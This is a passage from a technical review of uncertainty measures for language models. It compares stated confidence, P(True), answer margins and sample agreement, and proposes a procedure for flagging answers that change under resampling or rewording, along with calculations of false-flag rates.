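They also measured how often a right sample had higher confidence than a wrong sample for the same question, where chance would give 50%. The last column shows how many samples an ordinary vote needed, on average, to match a weighted vote with ten samples.

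| Source of confidence | Right sample scored higher | Samples needed to match ten |
|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Model states 0 to 100 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Average token probability of the whole response | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 62.3% | 18.6 |

Stating 0 or 1 was the best-calibrated method but the worst at choosing between samples. Good calibration can come entirely from differences between questions.

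These results don't contradict Bahuguna's, because the measures differ. For P(True), the model reviews a finished argument, and the response probability covers every token of the reasoning. The answer margin covers only the last step, after the reasoning has determined the answer. The benchmarks also differed, and the test of the margin checked only whether it exceeded 10 nats, which could miss finer differences.

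With ten samples, however, weighting by P(True) raised accuracy by only 1.1% in relative terms. P(True) is a reasonable way to break a tie between two answers, but the tie should still be flagged.

### Combining both into one score

Several methods merge confidence and agreement into a single number. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early one, by Chen and Mueller, that combined the agreement of several samples with the model's own rating of its answer. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply two kinds of uncertainty:

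uncertainty = u(answer) × average of (1 − similarity to each other sample)

The first factor can be the negative log-probability of the answer, with or without an adjustment for length. The second factor is one minus the average similarity, which is close to zero when the samples all mean the same thing. For an answer with probability 0.55 and an average similarity of 0.5, the score is 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30. For one with probability 0.95 and an average similarity of 0.95, it is 0.051 × 0.05 = 0.0026.

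The test used three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured how well the score chose which answers to reject, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On question answering, the length-adjusted version raised the result from 0.532 to 0.571 for Llama, from 0.587 to 0.613 for Mistral and from 0.627 to 0.647 for Falcon. But on summaries written by Llama, the result fell slightly, from 0.458 to 0.450.

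Multiplying the two measures is risky for flagging, because the product is near zero if either factor is. In the invented puzzle, the samples split 18 to 12, but a margin of 15 nats makes the uncertainty at the answer token about 0.0000003. A product based on that token would rank the puzzle among the most certain items. Vashurin and colleagues scored whole outputs instead of a final token, so this problem doesn't affect their results in the same way. Still, the rule should flag an item if either its agreement or its margin is low.

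The model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for the margin. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats. The rank correlations between formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, below the 0.60 the researchers had set as the minimum for treating them as one measure. On 842 questions where they had every signal, agreement over ten samples was about twice as good as stated confidence at separating questions by how likely the answer was to be right. They also sorted items into four groups by confidence and agreement, much like the table above, but the groups depended on the cut-off and didn't replicate. Any four-way classification, including the one above, may have the same problems.

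### When detection methods contradict each other

Cut-offs also explain some of the disagreement between published methods. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of deciding whether a model knows an answer, none of which counted repeated samples. The methods included token probability, stated confidence, a probe, and adding "none of the above" to the options.

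The researchers used each method to accept or reject every question, then counted how often two methods gave the same result for the same model. For Mistral 7B, the stated confidence and "none of the above" methods agreed on only 7% of questions in HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, but on 54% in MMLU.

Two methods that decided by coin toss would agree half the time, so noise alone can't explain 7% agreement. Agreement can be that low if one method accepts nearly everything and the other rejects nearly everything. If one accepts 95% of questions and the other 5%, independently, they agree on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%. Zhao and colleagues do report very different rejection rates. Two methods could even rank the questions in the same order and still disagree because their cut-offs differ. Comparing them after each has flagged the same share of questions would show how much real conflict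 remains.

A method can make different decisions about the same question when the prompt changes slightly, and different cut-offs can't explain this. With Mistral, adding extra spaces to the prompt changed 11% of the decisions based on token probability, and shuffling the answer options changed 25%. The decisions changed partly because the model's answers did. Among the questions that the method accepted both before and after shuffling, the model gave the same answer on only 66%. A flag based on a single prompt can therefore be as unstable as the answers it is meant to check.

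### When the winning answer changes between runs

Large samples don't remove the dependence on the prompt. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data that Ding collected from 53 course participants. For GPT-4.1 mini, they paired two runs of 50 samples on the same question and checked whether both had the same most common answer.

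| Questions | Agreement in one run | Pairs | Winner changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.28 to 0.72 | 58 | 64% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.72 to 0.98 | 50 | 44% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.98 or more | 70 | 17% |
| AIME | 0.06 to 0.28 | 54 | 91% |
| AIME | 0.28 to 0.84 | 61 | 79% |
| AIME | 0.84 or more | 60 | 78% |

Overall, the winner changed in 40% of the GPQA pairs and 82% of the AIME pairs. AIME answers are whole numbers rather than one of four options, so two runs can differ in many more ways.

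Random sampling alone can't produce the 17%. If 49 of 50 samples agree, the answer's true share is very likely above 0.89, and a second run of 50 from the same distribution would almost never have a different most common answer. Something else must have changed between the runs. The participants wrote their own prompts, the paired runs came from different batches of the data, and temperature wasn't recorded. The figures therefore measure how much answers vary across ordinary users' setups, which is more than they would vary across fresh samples from one fixed prompt.

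A second experiment supports this reading. Zhang, Tang and colleagues drew four runs of 32 samples per question from five open models, using one prompt and fixed settings. When the winning answer was wrong, agreement almost exactly matched what independent draws from fixed preferences for each question would produce. In the GPT-4.1 data, the same calculation left part of the agreement unexplained, especially on AIME. Allowing preferences to vary from run to run more than accounted for the AIME gap. The two datasets also came from different models, so the comparison doesn't prove that the prompts were responsible.

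Rewording a question may reveal instability that resampling answers to the same prompt misses. Getting 49 matching answers out of 50 is strong evidence that the answer is stable across samples, but it doesn't show whether the answer would change if the question were reworded.

### Direct tests of flags

A few studies test whether a single measure predicts which answers will change, including the earlier test in which the margin predicted errors on rewritten questions. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) made small changes to French questions, such as dropping accents and apostrophes or adding typing errors. It tested six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on 3,360 items with fixed options. Answers that went from right to wrong came disproportionately from the quarter of items with the smallest original margins. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage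 points even with the heavier edits, so this was a mild test.

*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) comes closest to testing a working flag. It used the entropy of a single answer to predict, with an AUROC of 0.823, whether a medical model that reads images would change its answer when the question was reworded. Setting aside the 20% of items with the highest entropy lowered the rate of changed answers from 12.1% to 5.7%, so the model changed its answer on about 38% of the items set aside, and the flag caught about 62% of all changes. The error rate among the remaining items also fell, from 8.6% to 3.3%.

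There seems to be no published test of a rule that combines agreement and margin on factual questions. The procedure below therefore rests on indirect evidence, and anyone who uses it will need to test whether it works on their own questions.

### A flagging procedure

1. Define a change before sampling. A workable definition is that the most common answer, after grouping by meaning, differs between two runs.
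2. Set aside 200 random items for choosing cut-offs. Draw eight samples of each at T = 1 and, if the model answers directly, compute the answer margin. Then reword these items and record which answers change.
3. Choose cut-offs that catch most of the changes without flagging more items than anyone can check. Fix them, and leave these 200 items out of the final results.
4. Flag each remaining item if its agreement or its answer margin is below the cut-off. If the model reasons first, use agreement alone.
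5. Redraw 30 samples with the original prompt, both for the flagged items and for a random selection of unflagged ones.
6. Reword the same items in five ways, with six samples of each wording.
7. Report how often the answer changed in each group, separately for redrawing and rewording.

Agreement is detailed enough for this purpose. Zhang, Tang and colleagues compared it with the probability that two random samples match, which also depends on the other answers. The two predicted correctness about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.770 and 0.769.

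#### False flags

Eight samples take little compute but give a noisy estimate of how often the model gives each answer. If an item's leading answer has a true share of 0.8, that answer will appear five or fewer times in eight samples about 20% of the time. The table gives the chance that an item with two possible answers is flagged.

| True share of the leading answer | Flag at 5 or fewer of 8 | Flag at 18 or fewer of 30 |
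|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 0.90 | 4% | almost 0 |
| 0.80 | 20% | 1% |
| 0.60 | 63% | 56% |
| 0.50 | 71% | 80% |

With eight samples, the rule misses 29% of evenly split items. Flagging items when six or fewer samples agree would miss only 7% of them, but it would also flag half of the items with a true share of 0.8. The looser rule makes sense if the later checks take little effort.

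False flags can outnumber real ones when most items are stable. Suppose 900 of 1,000 items have a true share of 0.8 and the other 100 are evenly split. The stricter rule flags about 183 of the stable items and 71 of the split ones, so only 28% of the flags are right. The procedure therefore redraws flagged items. As in the earlier protocol, the new estimate should use only the fresh samples.

#### Reporting the results

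Checking only the flagged items would show how many flags were right but not how many unstable items the rule missed. Suppose the rule flags 150 of 1,000 items, and 60 of them (40%) change when reworded. Of 200 unflagged items chosen at random, 10 (5%) change. At that rate, about 43 of the 850 unflagged items would change, so the rule caught about 58% of all the items that change. The Wilson interval for 10 out of 200 is 2.7% to 9.0%, which puts the share caught between 44% and 72%.

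The redrawn samples are a control, because two runs of 30 samples on an evenly split item will have different most common answers about half the time, even with the same wording. If 35% of flagged items change answer when redrawn and 40% when reworded, most of the instability comes from sampling. If the figures are 5% and 40%, most of it comes from the wording, and drawing more samples of the original prompt won't help.

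Where gold answers are available, the direction of the changes matters too. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) separates the chance that a right answer becomes wrong under paraphrasing from the chance that a wrong one becomes right. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out, so overall accuracy can hide both.
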